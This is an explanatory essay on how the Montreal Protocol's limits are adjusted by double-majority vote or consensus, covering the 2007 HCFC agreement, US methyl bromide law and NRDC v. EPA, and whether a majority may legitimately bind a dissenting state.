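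Abstaining instead of voting no can also decide the overall count. If 128 parties vote yes and 69 vote no, the proposal is four votes short of two-thirds. If five of the opponents abstain instead, the 128 yes votes are exactly two-thirds of the 192 cast, and the proposal passes as long as it has both class majorities. A government that wants to stop an adjustment under the present rule has to attend and vote no, whereas a large consumer could block one under the consumption test by staying away.

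In the last row of the table, three developed parties are enough to decide for all 49. A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision, would not necessarily prevent this. The 1989 draft offered a choice between a quorum of a majority and one of two-thirds of the parties. Either could be met without any developed party attending, because two-thirds of today's 198 parties is 132 and about 148 are developing. In practice, developed governments are unlikely to stay away from a vote that could change their obligations.

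The drafters wrote these rules before the double majority existed, and some would fit it awkwardly. For example, any party could demand a secret ballot. Officials would then have to collect each class's ballots separately to tell whether each had a majority. The draft also took the vote away from parties more than two years behind with their contributions, unless the reason was beyond their control. If the parties had kept that provision, unpaid contributions could also have changed the thresholds.

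### Fund decisions and timber votes

The London Amendment applied the same double majority to decisions about the Multilateral Fund, so contributors and recipients need each other's agreement. If a majority of each class were not required, recipients would now have enough votes to set the contributions themselves. Each class also chose its own members of the fund's first executive committee, which included the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union from one class, and Brazil, Egypt and Mexico from the other.

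Some decisions under Article 5 follow the same procedure. A developing party can notify the secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations because the promised money or technology has not arrived. The parties then decide what to do at their next meeting, and until then they may not start proceedings against that country for breaking the rules. If they cannot reach consensus, the decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of developing parties and a majority of developed parties. Neither group can therefore excuse the country or impose a response on it without support from the other.

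The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 divides 1,000 votes among producers and another 1,000 among consumers, and it weights the votes within each group. Each consumer starts with ten votes, and the rest go to consumers in proportion to their imports of tropical timber. If there were 30 consumers, their starting votes would total 300, leaving 700. A country with 40 percent of the imports would receive 280 of those, giving it 290 in all, while a country that imported almost nothing would have about ten. Producers' votes depend partly on their forests and their exports.

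Ordinary decisions that go to a vote need more than half of the votes cast in each class. The most important ones need two-thirds of the producers' votes, 60 percent of the consumers' votes, and the support of at least half of the members voting in each class. This last condition stops a few large traders from approving a decision on behalf of their class, but they can still block one. In the example, the country with 290 votes could block an important decision with allies holding another 111, if all the consumers voted.

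The timber agreement keeps a version of the weighting that the ozone parties abandoned in 1990, but applies it within each class, so a large importer has far more influence over its class than a small one does. Under the ozone rule, by contrast, the largest producer of a chemical has the same vote as a country that has never made it.

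## How adjustments have been adopted since 1990

The parties have adjusted the Montreal Protocol's limits at seven meetings, and the evidence indicates they have never voted on one of these adjustments. Each time, they negotiated until no government formally objected. If the double majority has affected the results, it has done so by influencing how governments bargain.

### What the seven meetings changed

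Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists the adjustments by meeting. The table gives the main changes.

| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Developed countries must end their use of CFCs and halons by 2000, apart from essential uses |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Developed countries' deadlines move to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform |
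| Vienna, 1995 | Developed countries must end methyl bromide use by 2010; developing countries get their first limits on methyl bromide and HCFCs |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide deadlines become 2005 for developed countries and 2015 for developing ones |
| Beijing, 1999 | Developed countries must stop making CFCs and halons for developing countries by 2010, and methyl bromide by 2015 |
| Montreal, 2007 | Both classes get an earlier HCFC phase-out |
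| Quito, 2018 | The parties may exempt essential uses from the HCFC phase-out |

DeSombre (2000) notes in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that many of the most dramatic changes to the timetables came through adjustments rather than amendments. The Global Atmosphere Division's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993), a British government paper, shows that the 1992 cuts required developed countries to reduce carbon tetrachloride, a solvent, to 15 percent of its baseline by 1995 and to zero a year later.

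Developing countries had longer to phase out CFCs, so factories in developed countries could make extra CFCs to supply them, even after customers at home had to stop using CFCs. According to the texts in the IEADB, the 1999 adjustments cut this extra production to 80 percent of its 1995–1997 average in 2003, 50 percent in 2005, 15 percent in 2007 and zero in 2010, when developing countries also had to stop using CFCs.

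Five of the seven meetings that adopted adjustments took place in the treaty's first eleven years. The parties have adopted none since 2018, and they have never adjusted the limits on HFCs.

### Whether the parties have ever voted

UNEP's report of the London meeting records that the parties adopted the 1990 adjustments by consensus. The best evidence for the whole period is a sentence in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty* (2023), a report by the international lawyer Malgosia Fitzmaurice for a learned society in the field. Fitzmaurice writes that Article 2(9) "has never been used".

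Fitzmaurice's claim is wrong if read literally. The 1997 and 1999 meetings both adopted adjustments under Article 2(9), and the 1997 decisions cite it by number. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* describes the 1990 and 1992 adjustments as adopted under that paragraph too. She presumably means that the parties have never used the vote, because she goes on to suggest that merely having that option may help them reach consensus. *The Montreal Protocol's Quiet Power*, by the non-governmental organisation SilverLining, supports that reading by describing the treaty as operating "by unanimous consensus".

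Calling the seven adjustments unanimous goes a little too far, because their adoption without a vote doesn't show that every government wanted all seven. *The New International Law-Makers* (Wiersema 2009), a study of how treaty meetings make law, distinguishes consensus from formal consent. A state deliberately accepts an amendment by ratifying it, but a consensus decision can bind a state that took no such step and may have disliked the decision but kept quiet.

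The parties have also left at least one proposed adjustment undecided. In 2005 the European Community proposed changing developing countries' timetable for methyl bromide. The parties deferred the proposal at their meeting in Dakar that December, and the Ozone Secretariat lists no later adjustment for that chemical. The Community could have asked for a vote by arguing that the parties had exhausted their efforts at consensus.

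### The 2007 agreement on HCFCs

By 2007, HCFC production and use in China and India were growing much as those of CFCs once had. Developing countries had strongly opposed a faster HCFC phase-out when the idea first came up around 2001, but in 2007 the parties agreed to one at a five-day meeting in Montreal. The *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, IISD's reporting service, describes the meeting in detail.

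Nine governments submitted six proposals, according to *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*, a US government summary. Argentina and Brazil submitted one together, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland submitted another, and Micronesia, Mauritius, Mauritania and the United States each submitted their own. Four of the six came from developing countries, two of them small island states. UNEP's *Provisional agenda* (2007) confirms that the governments filed all six as adjustments under Article 2(9) and that a working group had discussed them before the meeting.

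The agreed timetable changed the limits as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries' consumption | Cuts of 65% by 2010, 90% by 2015 and 99.5% by 2020; zero by 2030 | Cuts of 75% by 2010 and 90% by 2015; zero by 2020, except 0.5% for servicing until 2030 |
| Developed countries' production | Freeze from 2004 | The same cuts as for consumption |
| Developing countries' consumption | Freeze from 2016 at the 2015 level; zero by 2040 | Freeze from 2013 at the 2009–2010 average; cuts of 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025; zero by 2030, except an average of 2.5% a year for servicing until 2040 |
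| Developing countries' production | Freeze from 2016 | The same freeze and cuts as for consumption |

The agreement changed consumption in developed countries less than delegates suggested when they celebrated it as bringing both phase-outs forward by ten years. The old timetable already limited these countries to 0.5 percent of their baseline from 2020, and the 1995 adjustments had restricted that remainder to servicing existing refrigerators and air conditioners. The new timetable allows the same 0.5 percent for servicing over the same ten years. The main changes for developed countries were a deeper cut in 2010 and the new limits on production. Even these mattered little in the European Union, which had already banned the sale and use of newly made HCFCs from 2010, according to the industry group EFCTC (2007).

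Developing countries accepted much larger changes. Suppose a country used an average of 1,000 weighted tonnes a year in 2009–2010 and would have used 1,500 in 2015 without the new limits. The old timetable would have let it use 1,500 tonnes a year from 2016 to 2039, or 36,000 in total. The new one limits it to 900 tonnes a year through 2019, 650 from 2020 to 2024, 325 from 2025 to 2029, and an average of 25 in the 2030s. The total from 2016 to 2039 is then 8,725 tonnes, about a quarter of what the old timetable allowed.

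### What developing countries asked for

The meeting first discussed the proposals in an open group on Monday. From Tuesday to Friday a smaller group negotiated in private and spent much of its time on funding. Argentina and Brazil wanted a legal link between the new limits and funding. Japan was willing to maintain the Multilateral Fund at its existing level but not to increase it. Delegates also discussed whether the Fund should pay to convert factories built after 1995, and the needs of countries that used very small amounts of the controlled substances.

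The other main dispute was over the baseline. The United States suggested using 2008–2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009–2010 or later. If a country's use was growing by 10 percent a year, moving the baseline one year later would raise the baseline and every limit calculated from it by 10 percent. Choosing future years also gave countries a reason to use more HCFCs before the baseline was fixed. Early on Friday evening, the negotiators settled on the later baseline in exchange for deeper cuts by developing countries.

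The funding promise was that Multilateral Fund money in future three-year periods would be "stable and sufficient" to meet all the extra costs of complying with the faster timetable, but it included no figure. Developed countries also promised to take every practicable step to transfer the best available substitutes on "fair and most favorable conditions", a point India had raised at the start of the week.

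China was the largest producer of HCFCs and had been the main opponent of a faster phase-out, but it was more flexible than some delegates had expected. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that China obtained commitments on funding and access to alternatives in return. After the deal, China's representative warned of the economic difficulties but promised to meet the targets.

Other governments had their own reasons to agree. Developing countries' CFC phase-out would end in 2010, and some observers feared that donors would stop refilling the Fund, or merge it with another, if it had no new task. Many delegates from developing countries therefore saw new limits as a way to keep the funding. The United States wanted to act on climate change outside the UN climate negotiations, and HCFCs also trap heat. Estimates at the time put the climate benefit at 18 to 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide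 equivalent. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, a law journal article, gives 16 billion tonnes through 2040.

Kuwait had called a faster phase-out unrealistic, given Asia's growing cities and the lack of alternatives. The parties adopted the new timetable and, the same evening, approved Kuwait's request for a study of substitutes for cooling equipment in developing countries, including those with difficult climates.

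The agreement also left some questions for later. The parties agreed to consider exemptions for developed countries by 2015, and added the essential-use exemption in 2018. They were to review developing countries' 2.5 percent servicing allowance in 2025. Delegates meeting in Bangkok that July agreed to keep it and saw no need for a formal decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

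### What role the possible vote played

Governments had to negotiate the new limits in the 2007 agreement, so DeSombre's description of adjustments as "non-negotiated" fits it poorly. She is right that adjustments let governments avoid the long process of negotiating and ratifying an amendment. It is harder to tell whether the possibility of a vote affected the 2007 negotiations.

Fitzmaurice writes only that one "cannot exclude the possibility" that the option of voting helps the parties reach consensus. This is plausible because, if consensus were the only way to decide, one determined government could demand almost any concession in return for its agreement. When the others can vote, a government that expects to lose does better to bargain for changes than to refuse, because otherwise it may be bound by a text it did nothing to improve.

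Russia is the most plausible example from 2007. It was worried about the cost. As a developed country, it had to meet the earlier dates and could not get money from the Multilateral Fund. Its representative told the closing session that the faster phase-out would be difficult for Russia, but he did not try to block it. Russia could not have defeated the adjustment alone in a vote, so a formal objection might have gained it little.

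Russia may have had other reasons for not objecting. Its representative spoke of a wish for compromise, and an objection would have spoiled the treaty's twentieth-anniversary meeting. Russia also obtained exemptions at that meeting for CFCs used in inhalers and in its aerospace industry. However, the treaty's technical panel had already endorsed those requests, and no published account links them to the HCFC deal.

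The promise of money and technology explains China's agreement in 2007 better than fear of losing a vote. The voting rule was the same in 2001, when developing countries opposed faster cuts, and it did not produce an agreement. By 2007, what each side could offer and stood to gain had changed. A vote would also have been a poor way to deal with China, the largest producer, because the other parties needed it to close or convert its factories.

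The Earth Negotiations Bulletin account mentions no vote on HCFCs and no threat to call one. A delegation could have threatened a vote privately, since most of the bargaining took place behind closed doors and delegates said little about it until they had a deal. The direct evidence shows that the parties exchanged earlier deadlines for funding and technology. It is reasonable to guess that the possibility of a vote made this exchange easier, but the option of voting does not always produce agreement, as the deferral of the methyl bromide proposal in 2005 shows.

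### Why agreement was possible

The parties could often reach consensus because the costs were manageable and they had ways of sharing them. The development of substitutes mattered most. When governments negotiated the original treaty, industry had no obvious replacement for CFCs and expected any it found to be expensive. DeSombre explains that early US restrictions pushed companies to look for one. Some of the largest makers of the old chemicals then became the main inventors of the new ones, so they could profit from a ban. American companies also preferred international limits to strict domestic rules that their foreign competitors could ignore. The change cost far less than many had predicted.

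Governments were less sure about substitutes for HCFCs. In 2007 the European Community said that alternatives existed for most uses, but Tanzania asked for more information about them and China complained of a lack of alternatives. Some of the alternatives were HFCs, which environmental groups warned would worsen climate change. In 2016 the parties had to control HFCs too.

The Multilateral Fund made new limits affordable for developing countries, and donors had some assurance that it would not pay for everything. DeSombre reports that the Fund's executive committee, at its third meeting, rejected every work programme from the UN agencies and the World Bank because the programmes were confusing and overlapped. By 2007 donors had pledged more than $2 billion to the Fund.

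Developing countries got 14 more years than developed countries to phase out CFCs, and ten more for methyl bromide and HCFCs. This let them wait until others had tested the substitutes and, often, brought down the price. In 2000, DeSombre still thought it an open question whether the largest developing countries would meet their deadlines. The Ozone Secretariat now says that 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting chemicals have been phased out worldwide.

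The treaty limited trade with non-parties, so a country that did not accept the controls could lose both its suppliers and its export customers. In 1997, for example, the parties banned trade in methyl bromide with states that had not ratified the amendment controlling it. These measures probably helped adjustments too, since a government unhappy with a new limit risked losing trade if it left the treaty. They worked less well against smugglers. By one estimate, a fifth of the trade in ozone-depleting chemicals was illegal in 2007.

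Expert panels gave delegates a common starting point. In 2007 the technical panel recommended a faster HCFC phase-out, and its members advised the closed negotiating group. But the panel had not worked out which substitutes were most cost-effective, so governments still had to argue about how much money developing countries would need. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 October* (2022) calls the panels' work the foundation for that year's negotiations and says the panels are widely seen as central to the treaty's success.

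### What the parties could not agree in Kigali

At their meeting in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, the parties adopted 22 decisions, none of which was an adjustment. The hardest negotiations were over the Multilateral Fund and continued into the early hours of Saturday. The parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier contributions.

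The Secretariat says this will provide "continued and adequate support", but the total is well below the technical panel's estimate of the Fund's needs. Developing countries could reasonably ask whether it is the "stable and sufficient" funding promised in 2007. Calling a vote would have helped them little, because a larger sum would still have needed the support of a majority of developed countries.

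Delegates failed to reach a decision on measuring controlled chemicals in the air. Many regions, especially in the global South, have too few monitoring stations, which makes it harder to trace unexplained emissions such as those of HFC-23. The parties agreed that the problem was important. They discussed who would run and pay for new stations, who could use the data and who would be liable if something went wrong, but they could not settle matters such as the operating arrangements for potential host countries.

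The parties also failed to agree on how to strengthen the treaty's institutions. The proposals covered import and export licences, data reporting and illegal trade, and the parties could not agree even on additional optional tools. They had already postponed a decision on the subject in 2025 and will return to it in 2027. They did adopt a decision on HFC-23, but it only encourages governments to share emissions data voluntarily and asks scientists for further analysis.

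These outcomes show how consensus can delay or weaken a decision. None of these matters falls under Article 2(9), so the outcomes are not evidence of how an adjustment would have fared. For example, a majority that wanted more monitoring stations could not have used that article to require any country to host one.

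## What happens to a state that disagrees with an adjustment

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol bind even the parties that oppose them, but "binding" can mean three things, and an adjustment can bind a party in one sense but not another.

Under international law, a limit is binding if other states can hold a government to it. Inside a country, it is binding if judges and officials must apply it, which usually depends on a national statute. It is binding in practice if factories and importers comply. A government can therefore have an international obligation to make a cut that its own courts will not order. Someone also has to stop a chemical factory that exceeds the limit, whereas a chip can be designed to lock when its firmware expires.

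### No way to opt out

Some treaties let a joining state opt out of a clause through a formal statement called a reservation. Article 18 of the Montreal Protocol forbids reservations, so no state could join and exempt itself from Article 2(9). Under Article 17, a state that joins late takes on the limits in force at that time, so a state cannot escape an adjustment by leaving and rejoining under the milder limits of 1987.

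Article 2(9) has no opt-out for parties that object to an adjustment. The omission seems deliberate, because the treaty includes an opt-out elsewhere. Article 4 provides for lists of products, such as those containing CFCs, that parties must not import from non-parties, and only "Parties that have not objected" to a list have to apply it.

A government that dislikes an adjustment can comply anyway, ask for an exemption, break the limit or leave the treaty.

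### Complying and asking for exemptions

A government that complies still has some flexibility. It can transfer part of its production allowance to another country, as long as their combined production stays within their combined limits. If two countries may each make 100 tonnes and one needs only 60, the other can make 140. Transfers stop being useful once the limit is zero. Companies can also keep using old stocks after a phase-out, because the treaty limits production and trade rather than use.

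The parties can exempt uses that they agree are essential or, for methyl bromide, "critical". A government cannot grant itself a critical-use exemption, because Article 2H lifts the ban only "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" production or consumption. To get one, a state that opposed an adjustment needs the agreement of the governments it disagreed with. Methyl bromide that a country uses to treat goods in quarantine or before shipment does not count towards its limit.

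### Breaking the limit

UNEP's *Annex II* (1998) sets out the procedure for suspected breaches. Another party can complain in writing, with evidence, or the secretariat can raise a problem it notices in the data. A party can also report itself if it cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts". That wording suits a government that tried and failed better than one that refuses on principle.

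The secretariat must forward a complaint to the accused party within two weeks, and that party has at least three months to reply. The file must reach the Implementation Committee within six months. The committee has ten parties, elected for two years, and normally meets twice a year. It can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation, and a member involved in a case may not help draft the recommendations on it.

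The committee's task is to seek an "amicable solution". The Meeting of the Parties can then call for steps to restore compliance, including help for the country concerned. The procedure leaves those steps open and mentions no fines.

UNEP's list of non-compliance decisions includes rich countries such as France and Greece as well as small ones such as Fiji. Greece's case concerned its CFC production in 2005 and a transfer of production rights, and does not appear to have involved a refusal to accept an adjustment. The parties adopted a non-compliance decision on Micronesia in 2005. Their 2009 decision on the country was titled "Compliance", which suggests that Micronesia had returned to its limits.

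### Leaving the treaty

Under *Article 19*, which UNEP reproduces, a party can give notice of withdrawal once it has been subject to the first CFC limit for four years. Withdrawal takes effect one year after the depositary receives the notice, or later if the party prefers. Since an adjustment normally takes effect six months after the depositary announces it, a state that gave notice on the day of the announcement would still be bound by the adjustment for about six months.

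This overlap rarely matters, because adjustments usually set deadlines years ahead. A developed country that objected in 1997 to ending methyl bromide use by 2005 could have waited until late 2003 to give notice. It would still have had to make the smaller cuts due in 1999, 2001 and 2003.

A state cannot withdraw from a single adjustment. To avoid one, it must leave the whole treaty and give up its vote, and the remaining parties must then ban trade with it in the controlled chemicals. A developing country would also lose its claim on the Multilateral Fund.

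A threat to leave can still help a state bargain. By October 1994, developed countries had paid only $216 million of the $393 million they had pledged to the fund for 1991–1994, and the fund had paid out $25 million. India threatened to withdraw unless developed countries honoured their commitments, as Duval (1999) reports in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*. India's complaint was about money rather than an adjustment, but a large developing country could use the same threat against a new limit.

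China remained a member but made its compliance conditional. In 1996 its government estimated that replacing CFCs in refrigerator production would cost $260 million, and warned that it could not meet its commitments without more money and technology. According to Duval, state planners were at the same time aiming for a 30 percent increase in refrigerators that used CFCs. Although the limits were binding on China under international law, its compliance depended partly on who paid for the replacement of CFCs.

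### How American law treats methyl bromide

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil to kill pests before planting. Congress wrote the ozone treaty into American law in 1990 by amending the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turns the Act's requirements into detailed rules for companies.

At first the United States was stricter than the treaty required. In December 1993, EPA added methyl bromide to its list of the most damaging ozone-depleting chemicals. Under the Act, production of a chemical newly added to that list had to end within seven years of the following January, so EPA set a deadline of 1 January 2001. At the time, the treaty required developed countries only to freeze their production and consumption of methyl bromide.

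The 1997 adjustment gave developed countries until 2005 to phase out methyl bromide. Congress responded on 21 October 1998 by amending the Clean Air Act to bar EPA from ending production before 2005. The amendment also required EPA to set a phaseout schedule "in accordance with, but not more stringent than" the treaty's schedule as it stood that day.

EPA carried out this change in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2000), where it wrote that it had "no discretion to alter the schedule". The new schedule allowed companies to make or import 50 percent of their 1991 level a year in 2001 and 2002, and 30 percent a year in 2003 and 2004. That totaled 1.6 times the 1991 annual amount, whereas EPA's earlier rule would have allowed none in those four years. In testimony to Congress, EPA (2003) attributed the change partly to "the desirability of ensuring harmonized requirements".

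The United States did not dissent in 1997, and Congress adopted the deadline the parties had agreed. But Congress tied the law to the treaty's schedule as it stood on a fixed date, so EPA could not be stricter than that schedule even if the parties later agreed on an earlier deadline.

### What the ceiling would do to a stricter adjustment

If the parties had voted in 2000 to move the deadline from 2005 to 2003, the treaty would have required the United States to end production by 2003, while the 1998 amendment required EPA to allow it until 2005.

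Other parts of the Clean Air Act support the opposite conclusion. The Act defines the Montreal Protocol as including "adjustments adopted by Parties thereto", according to the U.S. Code (2015). EPA must speed up its schedule whenever the parties modify the treaty to require faster cuts than the Act does. If the Act and the treaty conflict, "the more stringent provision shall govern", under another section of the U.S. Code.

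An environmental group could argue that the 2003 deadline would therefore apply. The 1998 amendment expressly overrides only two subsections of the Act, and neither contains the duty to speed up or the rule on conflicts. Growers could reply that the amendment is newer and deals specifically with methyl bromide, and that Congress had no reason to include a date if later adjustments were going to apply anyway. The growers' argument seems stronger, because the date would have almost no effect on the other reading, but the wording does not settle the matter.

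If the growers were right, the United States would be in breach of the treaty from 2003. Under international law, a country's own legislation does not excuse a breach, so other parties could start the non-compliance procedure. EPA could not end the breach without a new law from Congress.

The parties tightened the methyl bromide controls after October 1998 by limiting how much developed countries could produce for developing ones. This did not change the deadline for developed countries' own use, so it did not test the ceiling.

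Congress set no comparable ceiling for HCFCs. The Act's schedule let each company produce up to its baseline amount until 2030. The 2007 adjustment required much earlier cuts, so the Act obliged EPA to issue rules with a faster schedule. EPA must therefore follow new adjustments for HCFCs but, on the likelier reading of the same statute, disregard them for another group of chemicals.

### The fight over critical uses

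As the 2005 deadline approached, many American growers said they still had no adequate substitute for methyl bromide. In 2002, EPA invited them to apply for critical-use exemptions. In February 2003, the United States asked the parties to exempt about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses. That was 39 percent of the 1991 level and the largest request from any country, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

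The parties deadlocked over the exemptions in November 2003 and called an extraordinary meeting for March 2004. There, European Union negotiators, who wanted to keep to the 2005 phase-out, clashed with 13 industrialised countries that wanted exemptions. The parties eventually allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005. Companies could make or import 7,659 tonnes of this, and the rest had to come from existing stocks.

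If 10,000 tonnes was 39 percent of the 1991 level, then 7,659 tonnes was about 30 percent. The limit for 2003 and 2004 was also 30 percent, so the first year of the phase-out barely changed how much the United States could make or import. A government that dislikes a deadline may gain more from a generous exemption than from voting against the deadline.

The parties had attached conditions to the exemption. In 1997 they decided that countries should allow new production only after taking all feasible steps to reduce the need for it, and only if existing stocks were insufficient. In 2004 they told governments to apply those criteria and take stocks into account. EPA still authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. It also let users without a critical need draw on the stockpile, which appeared to be at least as large as the American exemption for 2005.

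### NRDC v. EPA

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued EPA, arguing that the agency had violated the parties' decisions and therefore the Clean Air Act, which allows critical-use exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". NRDC's expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers.

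Judges on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, first dismissed the case because they thought the risk to NRDC's members was too small to give the group a right to sue. They changed their minds after the two sides supplied new information implying that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule.

NRDC still lost in the D.C. Circuit. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), Judge Randolph wrote that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them. He described Article 2H as an "agreement to agree", in which the parties promised to settle the details of exemptions later. In his view, the later decisions filled gaps in the treaty instead of interpreting its words.

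Randolph compared this to a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think American law had changed. He also noted that the parties had not started the non-compliance procedure against the United States, which he took as a sign that they saw their decisions as political commitments.

The court also had a constitutional concern. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The judges chose a reading of the Clean Air Act that let them avoid deciding whether the Constitution permits this.

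### What the court did not decide

The D.C. Circuit ruled only on the decisions on critical uses, which NRDC and EPA agreed were not adjustments, so the case is not a ruling that adjustments have no force in American courts. The court noted twice that the Act's definition of the Protocol includes adjustments. It also treated the 2005 phase-out, which the parties had set by adjustment, as part of the treaty.

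That phase-out raised little constitutional difficulty because the 1997 adjustment was already in force when Congress acted in October 1998, so Congress knew which schedule it was adopting. Delegation is a more serious worry when the parties adopt an adjustment after Congress has legislated, as they did with the HCFC timetable in 2007. Even then, companies face a new limit only after EPA, an American agency, has asked for public comment and issued a rule.

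In a comment on a blog post about the case, the law professor John Knox argued that the court's reasoning could still create problems for adjustments. Article 2(9) makes an adjustment binding, so judges could hardly call it a mere political commitment. But if it is binding and the Clean Air Act requires EPA to follow it, judges would have to address the constitutional question they avoided in 2006.

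Duncan Hollis, who was a lawyer for the US delegation when the parties negotiated the exemptions, wrote the post, *NRDC v. EPA*, for the international law blog Opinio Juris. He criticised the court for considering only two possibilities, that the decisions were political commitments or that American courts could enforce them. A decision can also bind the United States under international law without being enforceable in its courts. Hollis wrote that he had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the decisions had no legal force.

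Hollis also interpreted the parties' silence differently, suggesting that they may have taken no action against the United States because they thought EPA had complied. He feared that the ruling would let EPA ignore the exemption limits altogether, and that other courts would apply the same reasoning to international rules on aviation, shipping and whaling.

Knox agreed that the court had overlooked the middle possibility, but saw why it was hard to adopt in this case. The Clean Air Act requires exemptions to be consistent with the Protocol, so a decision binding under the Protocol might automatically have become enforceable in court.

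In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice created an obligation for the United States under international law, but that American courts could not enforce it unless Congress passed a law implementing it. This supports the D.C. Circuit's refusal to enforce the exemption decisions more than its description of them as political. Adjustments have a stronger claim to enforcement in American courts because Congress has already included them in the Clean Air Act.

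## Whether a majority may bind a state that voted no

An adjustment can legally bind a state and still leave open whether the other parties had any right to impose it. An outvoted government may accept that it ratified the treaty and that the meeting counted the votes correctly, but still ask why other governments should decide what its factories make.

In *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (1999), Bodansky called legitimacy "a problem only just becoming visible". International lawyers had concentrated on which environmental standards the world needs and how to make them effective. He expected legitimacy to become a central issue as authority moved from national governments to international bodies, because people would see the process as insufficiently democratic. His later handbook chapter, *Legitimacy*, asks whether a majority under the Montreal Protocol may compel the states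 that disagree with it.

### Legitimacy, legality and acceptance

Here, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to make rules for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* similarly describes authority as a right to issue commands and possibly to enforce them.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, split the right to rule into two parts. An institution's officials must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. The people or states under the rules must also have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they like the particular rule. For example, someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason to follow even one she thinks useless.

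Legality concerns only whether a rule was made through the recognised legal procedure. Two dictatorships could complete every formality for a treaty to share lists of banned books without gaining a moral claim to their citizens' obedience.

No government formally objected to any of the seven ozone adjustments, which is some evidence that governments accept the procedure. It doesn't show that they ought to accept it, because a widely held opinion about whether an institution has the right to rule can be wrong either way.

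Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. States disagree about what justice requires, and if each supported only institutions it considered fully just, few would survive to make anything fairer. A government can therefore think a timetable unfair and still have good reason to follow it. Buchanan and Keohane also set a lower standard than philosophers usually apply to national governments, because international bodies seldom use force or claim a right to use it.

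### The argument from advance consent

Many international lawyers hold that a state has only the obligations it has consented to. Majority voting looks incompatible with that view, but a defender can reply that the outvoted state consented when it joined.

1. The state freely ratified a treaty that contains the voting procedure.
2. It could know at the time what kinds of decision the procedure covered.
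3. The disputed decision is of one of those kinds, and the parties followed the procedure.
4. The state has remained free to leave the treaty.
5. Therefore the decision binds the state, although it voted no.

The conclusion also assumes that consent to a procedure extends to results one dislikes. That seems right. If two people agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, the loser can't reject the result just because he lost. The serious objections are to the four premises, each of which is truer of some states than of others.

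### Pressure to join

The ozone treaty's trade restrictions put pressure on governments to join, so it is less clear that they joined freely. Buchanan and Keohane raise this problem about the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that a weak state would lose so much by staying out that its membership is "hardly voluntary", even if the state is a democracy.

*Against Consent* (Guzman, 2011) gives an example of pressure on states to consent. For years developing countries refused to accept stronger international rules on patents and other intellectual property. They agreed in the 1990s, after developed countries made the rules part of the negotiations that created the WTO. One interpretation is that this was a fair exchange for better access to foreign markets. Another is that developing countries had little choice, because the WTO was replacing the existing trading system and a country that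 refused would have lost the trade rules it already had.

The two interpretations differ over whether a country could have kept what it had by saying no. That suggests judging pressure in other treaties by whether it threatened something the state was entitled to keep. By this test the ozone treaty does fairly well. A state has a weak claim to keep trading in a chemical that damages everyone's atmosphere, and the trade limits also stop factories from moving to countries without controls. But a poor country that relied on imported CFCs for its refrigerators might reasonably say it had no real alternative.

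States also differed in how much they could influence the terms. The parties changed the treaty in 1990 partly to attract India and China, but a small state that joined a few years later had to accept the existing terms. The law treats these ratifications as equal, but India's is much better evidence of free consent.

Some ratifications come from governments that have no right to speak for their people. Buchanan and Keohane write that in such cases "there is no legitimacy to transfer". They reject requiring every state's consent because that would let tyrannies block valuable institutions. Instead, they propose presuming that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, though that consent is not enough by itself.

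The word "continuing" matters because a government that ratified in 1990 may have left office long before its successor loses a vote. Buchanan and Keohane mention that states could be required to reaffirm a treaty periodically. The ozone treaty has no such requirement, but its amendments have had a similar effect. A developing country that ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2020, for example, accepted an HFC timetable that was expressly open to adjustment, so its government can't say that only its predecessors agreed to the procedure.

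### Open-ended scope

Someone who signs a blank cheque has consented to very little in particular. Buchanan and Keohane argue similarly that when officials exercise discretion on the public's behalf, each extra step between citizens and a decision weakens the citizens' influence, until their authorisation is "merely nominal".

The parties' power to adjust the Montreal Protocol is bounded. The harshest adjustment they can make is to set a limit of zero at an early date, and a government can consider that possibility before it ratifies. In 1987, however, a government couldn't know how much a limit of zero would cost.

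A state that joined the United Nations in 1945 accepted a much vaguer commitment. The Security Council can impose duties on every member in response to a "threat to the peace", and nobody has settled exactly what that phrase covers. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members. Guzman calls the Council the closest thing the world has to a global legislature. He cites a count of 477 resolutions under this power since 1946, only 21 of them from the Cold War. Nearly all were aimed at small, weak or unpopular states. The power's open-ended scope is more dangerous for some members than for others, and the veto protects the permanent five from it.

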